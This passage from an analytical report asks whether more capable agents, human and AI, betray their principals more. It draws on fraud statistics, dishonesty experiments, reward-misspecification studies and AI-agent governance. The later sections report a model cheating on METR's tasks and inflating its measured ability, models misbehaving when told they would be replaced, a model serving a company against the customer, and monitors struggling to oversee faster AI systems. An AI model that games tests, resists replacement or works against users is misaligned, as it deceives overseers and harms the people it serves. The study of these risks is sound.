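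### What held the losses down

The studies agree fairly well that clients lose when they know less than the expert. Taxi passengers and mothers in labor did worse when they knew less, or seemed to, even though the experts were no smarter, and the figures for estate agents suggest the same. Most of the measured losses were modest, and probably few of these clients would have been better off with no expert. But these clients had a good deal of protection, so every estimate includes only the losses that protection didn't prevent.

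Taxi drivers can lose their licenses, and Greek law sets their fares. American financial advisers have public disciplinary records, and their clients won settlements. An owner can refuse an offer for her house, and a fund's investors can take their money out. Berk and Green's argument depends on investors being able to withdraw, because clients who couldn't leave a bad manager might do worse than they would in an index fund.

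The Athens experiment gives some idea of how much the fear of punishment matters. A driver can blame a detour on traffic, but he has no such excuse for a false bill. In the first 174 rides, drivers took 45% of passengers at least 5% farther than necessary but overcharged only 11% for the distance driven. Drivers may have had other reasons for preferring detours, but the difference is what we would expect if they cheated mainly when they had an excuse.

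The knowledge gaps in these markets were also fairly narrow. A tourist who can't follow the route still knows whether she has arrived at her hotel, and an obstetrician always has some patients who would recognize a needless operation. In Johnson and Rehavi's model, the chance of meeting such a patient protects everyone else, and this protection disappears fastest when almost nobody can check the expert's advice. None of these markets shows how experts would behave under those conditions.

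## Do abler employees, managers and officials cheat more?

The taxi and childbirth studies compare clients who know different amounts, so they measure the effect of the capability gap. Testing whether the agent's own ability matters requires comparing more and less able agents in similar jobs. Psychologists can do this for ordinary employees because many employers test applicants' intelligence and later record misconduct by those they hire.

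Psychologists call theft, sabotage, violence and other harmful conduct at work "counterproductive work behavior". The term is broader than agency loss because some of this conduct, such as punching a colleague, doesn't exploit the employer. *Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior* explains why many psychologists expected abler employees to behave better. Criminologists had found that people who score lower on intelligence tests break more rules, some misconduct at work is itself criminal, and the personality traits that best predict crime also predict misconduct at work.

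### Intelligence tests and misconduct at work

In *Cognitive ability predicts objectively measured counterproductive work behaviors*, Dilchert, Ones and colleagues (2007) compared police applicants' cognitive test scores with the incidents that police forces later entered in their records. Higher scorers had fewer incidents. The correlation was about −0.21 for offenses such as destroying property and −0.36 for offenses such as physical violence, so differences in ability accounted for roughly 4% and 13% of the differences in misconduct of each kind. The officers' level of education did not predict their misconduct.

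*A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh, 2014) pooled 35 sets of results and found a correlation of −0.02 between intelligence and misconduct at work, which is practically zero. But the correlation depended on who reported the misconduct. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, smarter people admit to as much bad behavior as anyone else, but their supervisors notice less of it.

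If abler offenders are caught less often, that could explain the police result even if abler officers behave no better. For example, 20 out of 100 able clerks and 20 out of 100 less able ones might pad their expenses, while supervisors notice six of the able offenders and ten of the others. A researcher who asks the clerks would find no difference, but one who reads the personnel files would conclude that able clerks are 40% less likely to cheat. The able offenders would also keep padding their expenses for longer, so each would cost the employer more.

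Supervisors may miss able employees' misconduct because those employees hide it well, or because supervisors think highly of anyone who does the job well and don't look very hard. In self-reports, clever employees may admit to less theft than they commit because they are quicker to see the risk, even on a form that promises confidentiality. If so, the true correlation between ability and cheating could be positive.

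An average near zero can also hide an effect on some people. Harris, in *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on the Link Between Personality*, proposes that ability restrains people whose personality inclines them to misbehave. Ability would make no difference to a conscientious clerk, who wouldn't steal anyway, but an impulsive clerk might steal less if he were better at foreseeing the consequences. This is still only a proposed explanation for the weak overall link, and Nye and Wee (2025), in *Do general mental ability and narrow abilities predict counterproductive work behavior?*, describe research directly connecting ability and misconduct as relatively scarce.

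### Rolling dice in private

Experimenters can avoid the problem of detection by giving everyone the same chance to cheat with no risk of getting caught. In Ruffle and Tobol's *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2016), 427 Israeli soldiers each rolled a die out of sight and reported the number. Each point they reported earned them half an hour's early release from the base on Thursday, so a soldier who claimed a six left three hours early. Nobody could tell whether a particular soldier had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5 across a large group.

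Soldiers who scored below 52, the minimum for officer training, on the army's entrance assessment reported 4.21 on average. Those who scored 52 or more reported 3.5, the average expected from honest soldiers. The lower scorers therefore took about 21 extra minutes each.

The army's score doesn't measure ability alone. It draws on school records and on questions designed to test honesty, and for men it includes a long interview. Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment in a Jerusalem shopping mall with 156 people who had finished their military service. Participants were paid 10 shekels per point (a little under $3) and also took two short reasoning tests, one of which was a set of 12 visual puzzles. Of the 40 people who solved nine or fewer puzzles, 19 claimed a six, when about seven would be expected to roll one. Of the 88 who solved 11 or 12, about ten claimed a six. How honest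 people considered themselves did not predict what they claimed.

Ruffle and Tobol think abler people looked past the obvious gain and saw costs that others missed, such as having to think of themselves as cheats. They warn that the result might reverse where the costs of cheating are obvious and the gains are hidden, because abler people would be more likely to spot the opportunity. Anybody can think of saying "six", so the experiment measures willingness to cheat but not skill at finding ways to do it. That skill matters a lot for agents. The factory manager in the earlier example did no harm until he was clever enough to think of padding his sales.

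Other experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether smarter people are more willing to cheat. Ruffle and Tobol report that Hartshorne and May studied over 10,000 children in the 1920s and estimated a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6 between intelligence and deception. Gino and Ariely found in 2012 that creative people cheated more but that intelligence made no difference. In 2013, Fosgaard and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to cheat. Keller and Kiss (2024) surveyed the same Hungarian schoolchildren in two years, with rewards at stake, and found no consistent link between dishonesty and any of eight characteristics, including cognitive ability and grades. These later studies did not reproduce the strong negative correlation from the 1920s, and the Israeli result may depend on the setting.

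Who benefits from the lie may also matter. *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (2021) again used a die and visual puzzles, but some participants rolled for themselves and others for a charity. High scorers were honest when they rolled for themselves, but their reluctance to lie disappeared when they rolled for the charity. An agent like that would sooner lie for an employer than steal from her, which might reassure the employer but puts her customers and the tax office at risk of being deceived.

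### How accountants measure a manager's ability

Researchers rarely have intelligence scores for company managers, so they infer ability from company results. The most common measure, used in *Managerial Ability and Earnings Quality* (Demerjian, Lev and colleagues, 2013), starts with how much revenue a company gets from its spending, equipment and other resources, compared with others in its industry. Researchers then subtract whatever the company's size, age, market share and similar features would explain, and credit the rest to its managers.

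If comparable companies turn resources worth 100 into revenue of 120, a manager who gets 130 has an unexplained advantage of 10. Some of that may come from luck or an old brand name. Fraud can also create such an advantage. A manager who really sells 120 and books another 12 in fake sales has an advantage of 12 and looks abler than an honest manager who sells 130. The data will count him as an able manager who cheated if someone later exposes him, and as an able and honest one if nobody does.

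Demerjian and colleagues found that companies with abler managers had to correct their published accounts less often, and that their profits were a better guide to later profits. These managers also made smaller errors in estimating how many customers would fail to pay their bills. This is good for shareholders, but much of it reflects skill rather than loyalty, since a loyal manager with poor judgment will also guess wrong about unpaid bills and have to correct the accounts later. However, *Managerial Ability and the Quality of Firms' Information Environment* (2018) describes the results on estimates in company accounts as somewhat mixed across measures of ability.

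Accurate forecasting can also help a manager shape the accounts. Suppose a company earns 120 this year and will earn 80 next year. A manager who foresees the fall can set aside 20 now and release it next year, so that both years show 100. A manager who can't predict next year's profit can't do this reliably. Accountants call it smoothing, and later research found that abler managers do it more. The same two years of smoothed accounts may help shareholders or cheat them. They may help if 100 is a fair picture of what the company normally earns, but they cheat shareholders if the company is in lasting decline and the manager wants to collect one more bonus.

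Tax is a clearer case of abler managers pushing harder against a rule. In *The Role of Managerial Ability in Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Koester, Shevlin and Wangerin (2017) found that companies run by the top quarter of managers by ability had tax rates 3.15% lower for the year, and 2.5% lower over five years, than companies run by the bottom quarter. The abler managers shifted more income to tax havens and did more state tax planning. Other researchers applied the same measure of ability to about 7,000 American companies between 1988 and 2009 and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that an able manager can earn more by running the business well than by spending time on tax schemes.

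Even if Koester and colleagues are right, tax avoidance mostly doesn't betray shareholders, since they usually keep the money. The conference paper *Does operational efficiency spill over onto the tax return?* has very similar findings and describes tax payments as an inefficient use of company resources, which is how a loyal and ruthless agent might see them.

### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected cases of employees stealing from or defrauding their own organizations since the 1990s. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Losses rose steeply with the offender's position and education.

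| Offender | Share of cases | A quarter of losses were below | Median loss | A quarter of losses were above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $10,000 | $52,000 | $305,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $30,000 | $125,000 | $564,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $96,000 | $475,000 | $3,200,000 |
| High school or less | 18% | $13,000 | $55,000 | $350,000 |
| Some university | 20% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $371,000 |
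| University degree | 47% | $27,000 | $145,000 | $800,000 |
| Postgraduate degree | 15% | $50,000 | $234,000 | $1,527,000 |

These figures show how much offenders took, but not how likely staff were to cheat, because they leave out everyone who stayed honest. More than 60% of the offenders had a degree. That would mean graduates were more likely to offend than other staff if 30% of all staff with access to money had a degree, but less likely if 80% did.

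The shares are even harder to interpret because ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. An examiner who had caught nine clerks stealing $50,000 each and one executive stealing $475,000 would have reported only the executive. Senior offenders are therefore probably overrepresented, and the reported typical loss is too high for every group.

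The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds. Executives' frauds lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 14 months for managers' and 8 for other employees'. If executives' frauds are harder to find, more of them are still running, and some will never be discovered. Their longer duration also explains part of the difference in losses. Executives took about nine times as much as ordinary employees, but over nearly three times as long, so they took roughly three times as much per month.

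Access to money could easily explain most of what remains, since a cashier cannot steal money she never handles. ACFE suggests much the same explanation for the differences by education, which is that better-educated offenders hold more complex jobs with more resources. The way ACFE counts losses also matters. When someone falsifies a company's accounts, ACFE records the size of the misstatement as the loss, which may be far more than anyone took. That kind of fraud appeared in 20% of cases involving executives and upper management, but only 3% of those in operations.

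Offenders with a postgraduate degree took roughly four times as much as those who had not gone beyond high school, and the ratio was similar for smaller, typical and larger frauds. We would expect that similarity if stakes explained the whole difference. The result would fit Hanson's rule that losses grow in proportion to what is at stake if the postgraduates also controlled about four times as much money, but ACFE did not ask how much money offenders controlled.

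Organizations also punished senior offenders more leniently. They fired 75% of the employees they caught but only 52% of the owners and executives. They imposed no punishment on 12% of owners and executives, compared with 2% of employees. This supports Stuart Armstrong's argument that agents behave worse where nobody can restrain them, though here the protection comes from rank, not intelligence.

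### Enron and FTX

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 with about $63 billion in assets. Jeffrey Skilling, its chief executive until that August, was a Harvard Business School graduate and a former partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with the company and helped it keep losses and debts out of its accounts. A special committee of Enron's board reported in February 2002 that the company had overstated its profits by almost $1 billion in little more than a year, and that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships. His gain was tiny compared with the loss to Enron's owners. A court sentenced Skilling to more than 24 years in prison and later cut the sentence to 14.

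FTX was an exchange where customers bought and stored cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked as a trader on Wall Street. He used customers' deposits to pay the debts and fund the investments of Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, and both companies collapsed in November 2022. The judge who sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024 put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for FTX's investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth on the day FTX failed, though many of the coins they had lost were worth far more by then.

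John Ray, who had managed what was left of Enron, took over FTX after its collapse. He told Congress that Enron's crimes were the work of sophisticated people who went to great lengths to keep transactions off the books, while FTX was "old-fashioned embezzlement". Fastow needed financial skill to build his partnerships. At FTX the theft itself was simple, and talent probably mattered mainly in attracting so much money.

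ACFE counted $3.4 billion in losses across 2,402 cases, after capping the largest losses so they wouldn't dominate the total. FTX's customers lost more than twice that amount. We can therefore learn little about the risk of rare, very large losses by comparing typical frauds.

### Officials hired on merit

Some governments hire officials through competitive examinations, while others give the jobs to political supporters. *The Merit of Meritocratization* (Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell, 2012) compared 52 countries, using experts' judgments of how each government recruited its staff. Countries that hired on merit had less corruption, even after allowing for many other differences. Paying officials well or guaranteeing them long careers made no clear difference. Oliveira and colleagues (2024) reviewed research from many countries and also linked hiring on merit with better government performance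 and less corruption.

Merit recruitment should bring in abler officials, but it may reduce corruption for a different reason. Dahlström and colleagues argue that it makes officials less dependent on politicians. A minister who wants to steer a road contract to a friend needs officials to cooperate. Officials who got their jobs from him depend on him and will probably keep quiet. Officials who passed an examination have their own careers to protect and gain little from his scheme. Ministers and these officials can expose each other, which would reduce corruption even if the examination picked people no cleverer than the minister's friends. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since honest governments may be more willing to introduce examinations.

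In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) tested honesty directly by asking Indian university students to roll dice in private. Students who appeared to cheat were more interested in government jobs. Among government nurses, cheating on the same task predicted absence from work without a valid reason, so the task seems to capture more than behavior in a game. Selecting the students with the highest ability would not have changed how much the recruits cheated on average. This suggests that examinations have little effect on how honest recruits are, and that merit systems have less corruption because of how officials depend on one another. The result also fits Huber and McCarty's argument that capable officials are easier to control, since an official can become more obedient without becoming more honest.

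### Educated leaders

Political leaders have far more freedom than the officials below them, and researchers disagree about whether educated leaders serve their countries better. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) studied more than 1,000 national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Countries with growing economies may be more likely to choose educated leaders, so they concentrated on leaders who died naturally or fell terminally ill in office, because the timing of these departures has little to do with the economy. They found that growth was higher under more educated leaders.

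Carnes and Lupu (2016), in *What Good Is a College Degree?*, reached a different conclusion after studying similar changes of national leader, close elections to the US Congress and audits of Brazilian towns. Politicians with college degrees did about as well as those without, or somewhat worse. Countries led by graduates were no more prosperous, graduates in Congress passed no more bills, and graduate mayors were no less likely to be corrupt.

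The two studies disagree about growth but not about cheating, because Besley and colleagues did not measure corruption. A leader can enrich both the country and himself. The Brazilian audits are the most useful evidence on betrayal because the federal government chose the towns by lottery. Auditors therefore examined towns where nobody suspected anything, which avoids the main weakness of ACFE's cases. An educated mayor might still be better at hiding what he took, and a degree is a poor substitute for an ability test. Among the police officers Dilchert and colleagues studied, test scores predicted misconduct but education did not.

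### Is it the same number of thefts, but larger ones?

One simple reading of these results is that abler agents betray their principals no more often than others but cause larger losses when they do. The evidence supports the claim about frequency fairly well for ordinary jobs. Employees' own reports show no link between ability and misconduct, supervisors' reports and the police records show less misconduct among the abler, and the audits found educated mayors no more corrupt than others. Only a few experiments suggest that abler people cheat more. The main doubt is that abler agents may hide misconduct better, which would make them look more honest than they are in every source except the dice games, and those games need no skill.

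The claim about size accurately describes the frauds that examiners report, but none of these studies compares able and less able agents who controlled the same amount of money. A bank could make that comparison if it had tested its tellers' intelligence before hiring them and then given them all tills with the same amount of cash. Without such a comparison, the larger losses that ACFE reports for educated offenders could be due entirely to the jobs they held.

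The reason may not matter much to a principal deciding whether to promote someone. If a junior bookkeeper has a 3% chance of stealing $50,000 in a given year, he costs his employer $1,500 a year on average. An abler colleague who controls more money might have only a 2% chance of stealing but take $200,000 when he does, so he would cost more on average, $4,000 a year, despite being more honest. If his better work earns the company an extra $10,000 a year, it should still promote him, and it could reduce the risk by requiring a second signature on large payments.

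## How far does the evidence apply to AI agents?

Most of the ministers, taxi drivers and fund managers in the human evidence worked under restraints. Somebody could punish or replace them, their abilities stayed within the human range, and they wanted things, such as money, that a principal could offer or withhold. This evidence is a good guide to AI agents only if they are under the same restraints or equally effective ones.

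### Can anyone hold an AI agent to a contract?

Stuart Armstrong thought nobody could count on institutions to restrain powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson agreed that institutions might fail if AI systems quickly became much more capable than people. But they expected contracts to hold while AI systems were about as smart as people, and possibly afterward if people used other powerful AI systems to enforce them. They added Ben Garfinkel's argument that if people couldn't hold AI agents to their agreements, they would soon notice and stop using them, so contracts should be enforceable wherever people do use AI agents.

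A commenter objected that this assumes much of what is in dispute. People will quickly notice if a delivery robot keeps the parcels, but they may notice too late if a bank's AI system approves bad 20-year mortgages, because the loans will look profitable for years before the borrowers default. The commenter accepted that trial and error gives some protection. Suppose 20 out of 100 AI systems break their agreements, 15 of them clumsily and 5 skillfully. Once users have dropped the clumsy ones, the share of cheats falls from 20% to about 6%, but nobody knows how to catch those that remain.

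Some agreements need no court to enforce them because both sides expect to gain from dealing with each other again. A supplier who earns 10 a year from a customer, and expects to do so for ten years, won't cheat her once to gain 50. Carlier and Davidson doubted that the prospect of future dealings would restrain an AI system too powerful for the police or the army to control. Such a system could get work done by copying itself, coercing people or dealing with other AI systems, so it would lose little if its human customers stopped dealing with it.

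Another commenter thought legal contracts were the wrong comparison. People delegate to computers by writing software, and they will probably delegate to AI agents by shaping the agents' motives. An agent with the intended motives doesn't need a court to make it keep the agreement. Developers then have to get the motives right, and a court can't do much for them if they fail.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines the same problem through agency law, which developed around human agents. A principal who is unhappy with a human agent can dismiss him, seek a penalty or warn others. Fines, prison and disgrace deter people because people value money, freedom and reputation, which AI agents don't value by default. Dismissal works whatever the agent values, but it is expensive if the agent runs something important, and a capable agent might resist it.

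Courts can still punish the companies that build AI agents, and Kolt cites an argument that these companies may care enough about their reputations to train their agents accordingly. This restores some of the missing restraint, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth 10 billion loses as much from a disaster that costs the public 10 billion as from one that costs 100 billion, so the threat of bankruptcy deters it less from the larger disaster, relative to the harm.

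### Would competition between AI agents help?

Carlier and Davidson thought competition might be fiercer between AI agents than between people, because copying a program is much easier than training another surgeon. One reader wondered why competition would leave any rent, since agents would keep accepting less until it was gone. Carlier and Davidson replied that eliminating the rent would require nearly perfect competition.

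The shop owner and her salesman illustrate a further reason. The salesman keeps a rent of 10 because 25 is the smallest bonus that makes working worthwhile for him. A rival might offer to do the job for a bonus of 20, but the owner should refuse, because the rival would then earn 6 on average by working and 8 by coasting. The rival could undercut the salesman only by paying for the job in advance, which requires savings he doesn't have. An AI agent usually has no savings either, so if it responded to rewards as the salesman does, competition would not remove its rent.

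Copies of an AI system also don't compete the way separate people do. If a treasurer steals, the next one may be honest, but another copy of an AI system that misbehaves will probably do the same in the same circumstances. The owner then has to find a different model, and only a few companies may supply them. In Kolt's example, a customer's AI agent haggles over a price with the seller's AI agent, and the same company built and runs both. Robin Hanson's list of things that make agency harder includes agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Copying makes an AI agent easier to replace, but it could also make coordination much easier.

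### Checking work that outruns the checker

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom Kolt quotes, see something close to a contradiction in asking people to monitor systems designed to outperform them. Speed alone makes monitoring difficult. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions an hour, ten of which are harmful, and an inspector can check 20 an hour. Even if she recognizes every harmful decision she checks, she has about a 2% chance of finding one in any given hour. Over a 40-hour week, her chance of finding at least one rises to about 55%, but by then the agent has made 400 harmful decisions.

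Other AI systems could do the checking. An AI monitor that read all 10,000 decisions and recognized 90% of the harmful ones would catch nine in the first hour. A copy of the agent with the same blind spots might catch none. Kolt considers the approach promising but possibly dangerous, because people who trust the monitors will rely on AI agents more, so a failure will do wider damage.

In other ways AI agents are easier to inspect than people. They can keep a full record of what they do. Developers know how they built an agent and what data they used, and they can often read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Researchers can also run experiments that nobody could run on a minister, such as testing an agent in a thousand staged situations before trusting it with real responsibility. One team deliberately built deceptive AI systems to find out whether safety measures would work on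 them.

Kolt warns that the system's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached its decision, and may become too long for anyone to follow. Supervision by another AI agent also has gaps. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* points out that each agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent will have read things its supervisor has not. The supervisor also usually sees an explanation the agent wrote afterward, not the reasoning that led to the decision.

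### An agent that works without pay

Most economic models assume that the agent works for pay. Carlier and Davidson expect AI agents to receive no wages and to work by default. They think this would change the models little, since a modeler could replace the wage with something else the system cared about, such as computing time. The agent's rent would then be the extra computing time it could use for its own purposes.

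An AI agent may not care about any such thing, which could make it much cheaper than a human agent. The salesman's rent is proportional to c, the trouble that hard work causes him. If working hard is no trouble to an AI agent, c is zero and so is the rent. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns against programming AI systems to value their own resources so that fines will deter them. That would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

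But an agent can have the wrong aims without wanting anything for itself. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some behavior, and this reward can fail in the same way as a bonus tied to an incomplete measure. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that developers can easily rule out harmful actions by adding simple terms to the objective. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, gives an example of how hard this might be: people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it finds a chemical reaction that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A developer could easily add a term to protect the oxygen, but only if she thought of it beforehand.

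Training may also reward an agent for serving someone other than the user. Private companies build the most advanced AI agents, and Kolt notes that such an agent could use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. It would then serve its maker against the customer's interests, like a financial adviser who earns a commission from the fund he recommends. The customer may not know about the conflict of interest.

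Kolt thinks AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not because they have the wrong motive. A customer service agent might misstate a company's refund policy because nothing in its training resembled the customer's question. A loyal agent of the same capability would make the same mistake, so this isn't an agency loss. Such mistakes should become rarer as AI systems improve.

### What can an AI agent do with its rents?

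Carlier and Davidson pointed out that models of agency measure an agent's rents but not what the agent later does with them. Cardinal Mazarin amassed a fortune but left Louis XIV on the throne. A minister who spent the same fortune on a private army might have taken the crown, but a model of ministers' pay would give the same rent for both ministers.

Hanson compared AI systems with slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. An AI system's owner could likewise take most of what it produces, leaving it only its agency rents. Christiano said much the same, adding that computers won't become rich merely by becoming superhuman. If AI agents can extract almost no rent, they probably won't gain much influence through wealth.

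Even small rents could give AI agents a sizable share of new wealth. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year and AI agents keep 5% of it, or 50. People receive the other 950 and save a fifth of that, or 190. If the AI agents save everything they receive, they will own 50 of the 240 in new savings, or about 21%.

An agent can accumulate wealth only if it keeps something from one task to the next. Carlier and Davidson point out that people switch some AI systems off after using them, which limits what those systems can carry forward. A system that keeps running might save money, buy computer hardware or gain influence over people. A law against AI systems owning property could hinder saving and buying hardware, but it would do little to limit the influence of a system whose advice a government depended on.

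### Hanson's case for expecting ordinary losses

In some ways Hanson's expectation of modest losses is easier to defend for AI agents than for people. Several problems on his list, such as impatience and risk aversion, come from human circumstances that AI agents may not share. A principal can test an AI agent thousands of times before relying on it, and an agent that doesn't get tired needs no bonus to work hard. Hanson also advised Carlier and Davidson to judge strange future scenarios by looking for similarly strange cases in the past. In the evidence on people, most clients who knew much less than their experts lost modest sums, and more capable employees did not clearly betray their employers more often.

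His view also doesn't require AI agents to be especially loyal, since people can lose a larger share of production to their agents and still end up richer. If AI raised production from 100 to 1,000 while the agents' share rose from 5% to 30%, people would have 700 instead of 95.

This argument is strong as long as people can dismiss agents who take too much, but weaker if they lose that ability. Once AI agents run a country's payment systems and power grid, dismissing them all could be ruinous, and people might have to accept losing 30% without knowing whether they would be losing 60% ten years later. We can't learn much about this from the human record, because a profession that became too greedy could never make itself irreplaceable by doing work that nobody else understood.

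### Early experiments on capability and disloyalty

Experiments on AI agents provide evidence that doesn't have to be extrapolated from people. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an experiment much like the example of the factory manager whose bonus followed reported revenue. They trained AI agents in four simulations, in which the agents controlled traffic, set restrictions during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played a video game. For each simulation, they defined a true reward that represented what they really wanted, but trained the agents on a flawed substitute. They made the agents more capable mainly by using larger neural networks, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

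In one traffic simulation, the agents controlled cars joining a busy highway. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars before they could join. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway far outnumbered those waiting to join, but it left the passengers in the waiting cars stuck.

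Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards. With five of them, larger networks did better on the flawed reward but worse on the true one. Whether this happened depended on what was wrong with the reward.

| Flaw in the reward | Rewards tried | Larger networks did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Right aims with the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different quantity, such as speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
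| The right kind of quantity, measured in too few places | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks reached a certain size. Someone who tested a series of small networks would have had little warning of the drop. Most of the flawed rewards rose and fell closely with the true ones, so they weren't obviously bad.

In one video game, however, greater capability did no harm because the best way to satisfy a flawed reward was also a good way to score. The reward encouraged a pilot to stay alive and shoot as little as possible, while the true aim was a high score. Larger networks flew more skillfully, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

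Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed rewards, so their figure of five out of nine doesn't show how often real developers get rewards wrong. But they changed the size of the network while keeping the reward and the simulation the same, so their results are unusually good evidence that greater capability can by itself make a tolerable reward harmful.

Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. They told each model to act as a shopping assistant in a customer's best interests but also to represent a company. In one test, the customer preferred an electric car, and the instructions described the assistant as deeply committed to Shell Oil's profits. The assistant had to choose between a Tesla and a gasoline-powered Porsche and explain its choice. They also told it whether Shell, the customer, both or neither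 would see the explanation.

GPT-4 acted in Shell's interests by choosing the Porsche in 233 of 240 trials, almost regardless of whether Shell would see its explanation. GPT-3.5, the less capable model, chose the Porsche between 62% and 77% of the time, depending on the settings, when Shell would see its explanation, but almost never when Shell would not.

Whether GPT-4 was the less loyal agent depends on who counts as the principal. Phelps and Ranson used Shell's values to represent the values a company trains into a model, and they treated the customer as the principal who was let down. In another test, the assistant represented OpenAI and the customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film. Both models chose a romantic comedy every time, which many people would approve of. The instructions also created the conflict, and they described Shell's opinions at much greater length than the customer's.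 GPT-4 may simply have been better at following them.

In later experiments, researchers looked for conflicts that come from the AI system's own situation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites 2025 simulations by Lynch and colleagues in which leading AI models misbehaved after learning that they were about to be replaced. According to the paper, the misbehavior was avoidable only if the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. If the same happened outside a simulation, the threat of dismissal, which keeps many human agents honest, could sometimes provoke an AI agent to misbehave. Because the researchers staged the threats, the simulations can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

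### Do abler models pursue the wrong goal or just make mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task again and again, usually at least 30 times, and divided the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias here means any error that the model makes consistently, whether or not it comes from a wrong goal. Variance measures how much the model's answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that is due to variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors follow no pattern scores 1.

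Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. Harder tasks take more reasoning, which could explain part of this. But even among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were more erratic, though about equally accurate.

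Capability had a less uniform effect. Within Qwen3, a family of models that share a design but differ in size, larger models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, as though the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

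Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be good news for principals in one respect, because erratic mistakes are mostly not agency losses. But a rising share of erratic error doesn't mean that the amount has risen, as these made-up figures show.

| Model | Total error | Consistent part | Erratic part | Error-incoherence |
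|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Larger | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% |

The larger model is more incoherent, yet it makes fewer errors of both kinds. The two kinds need different remedies. When Hägele and colleagues combined several attempts at a question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so ten attempts left about a tenth of it, but bias stayed the same. Combining attempts is also impractical when an action can't be undone, such as sending money to the wrong account.

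The more serious limit is that the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe there was no meaningful gap between what the developers rewarded and what they intended. The researchers worry that a poor training objective would produce a bias that comes to dominate, because greater capability removes the other errors but not that one. Pan and colleagues created this situation on purpose. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that greater capability makes an agent's results depend more on whether its developers chose the right objective.

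### A model that cheated on its tests

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. Cheating here means breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in it.

The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model fails half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting it as success raised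 the estimate to more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

A principal who looked only at finished work could therefore believe that the model handled tasks 24 times as long as those it could manage honestly. Fake sales can likewise make a company manager look more capable than he is. In both cases, the principal has to inspect the work to find out how much of the result is real.

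The model may have cheated because it couldn't solve a task honestly, but it still had to find a way around the rules, so a mere lack of competence doesn't explain its behavior. More capable models don't necessarily cheat more, though. When cheating counts as failure, Transformer puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by a rival company, Anthropic. If METR's comparison of cheating rates included those models, ability alone can't explain why Sol's rate was the highest. Companies train their models differently, and some training methods may reward finishing a task more than following its rules.

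METR could count only the cheating it detected, so a model that hid its cheating better would look more honest, just as a clever employee would. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which may have helped it catch more cheating. But because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal teams had to review and approve the published account.

### More misconduct, or more harm per case?

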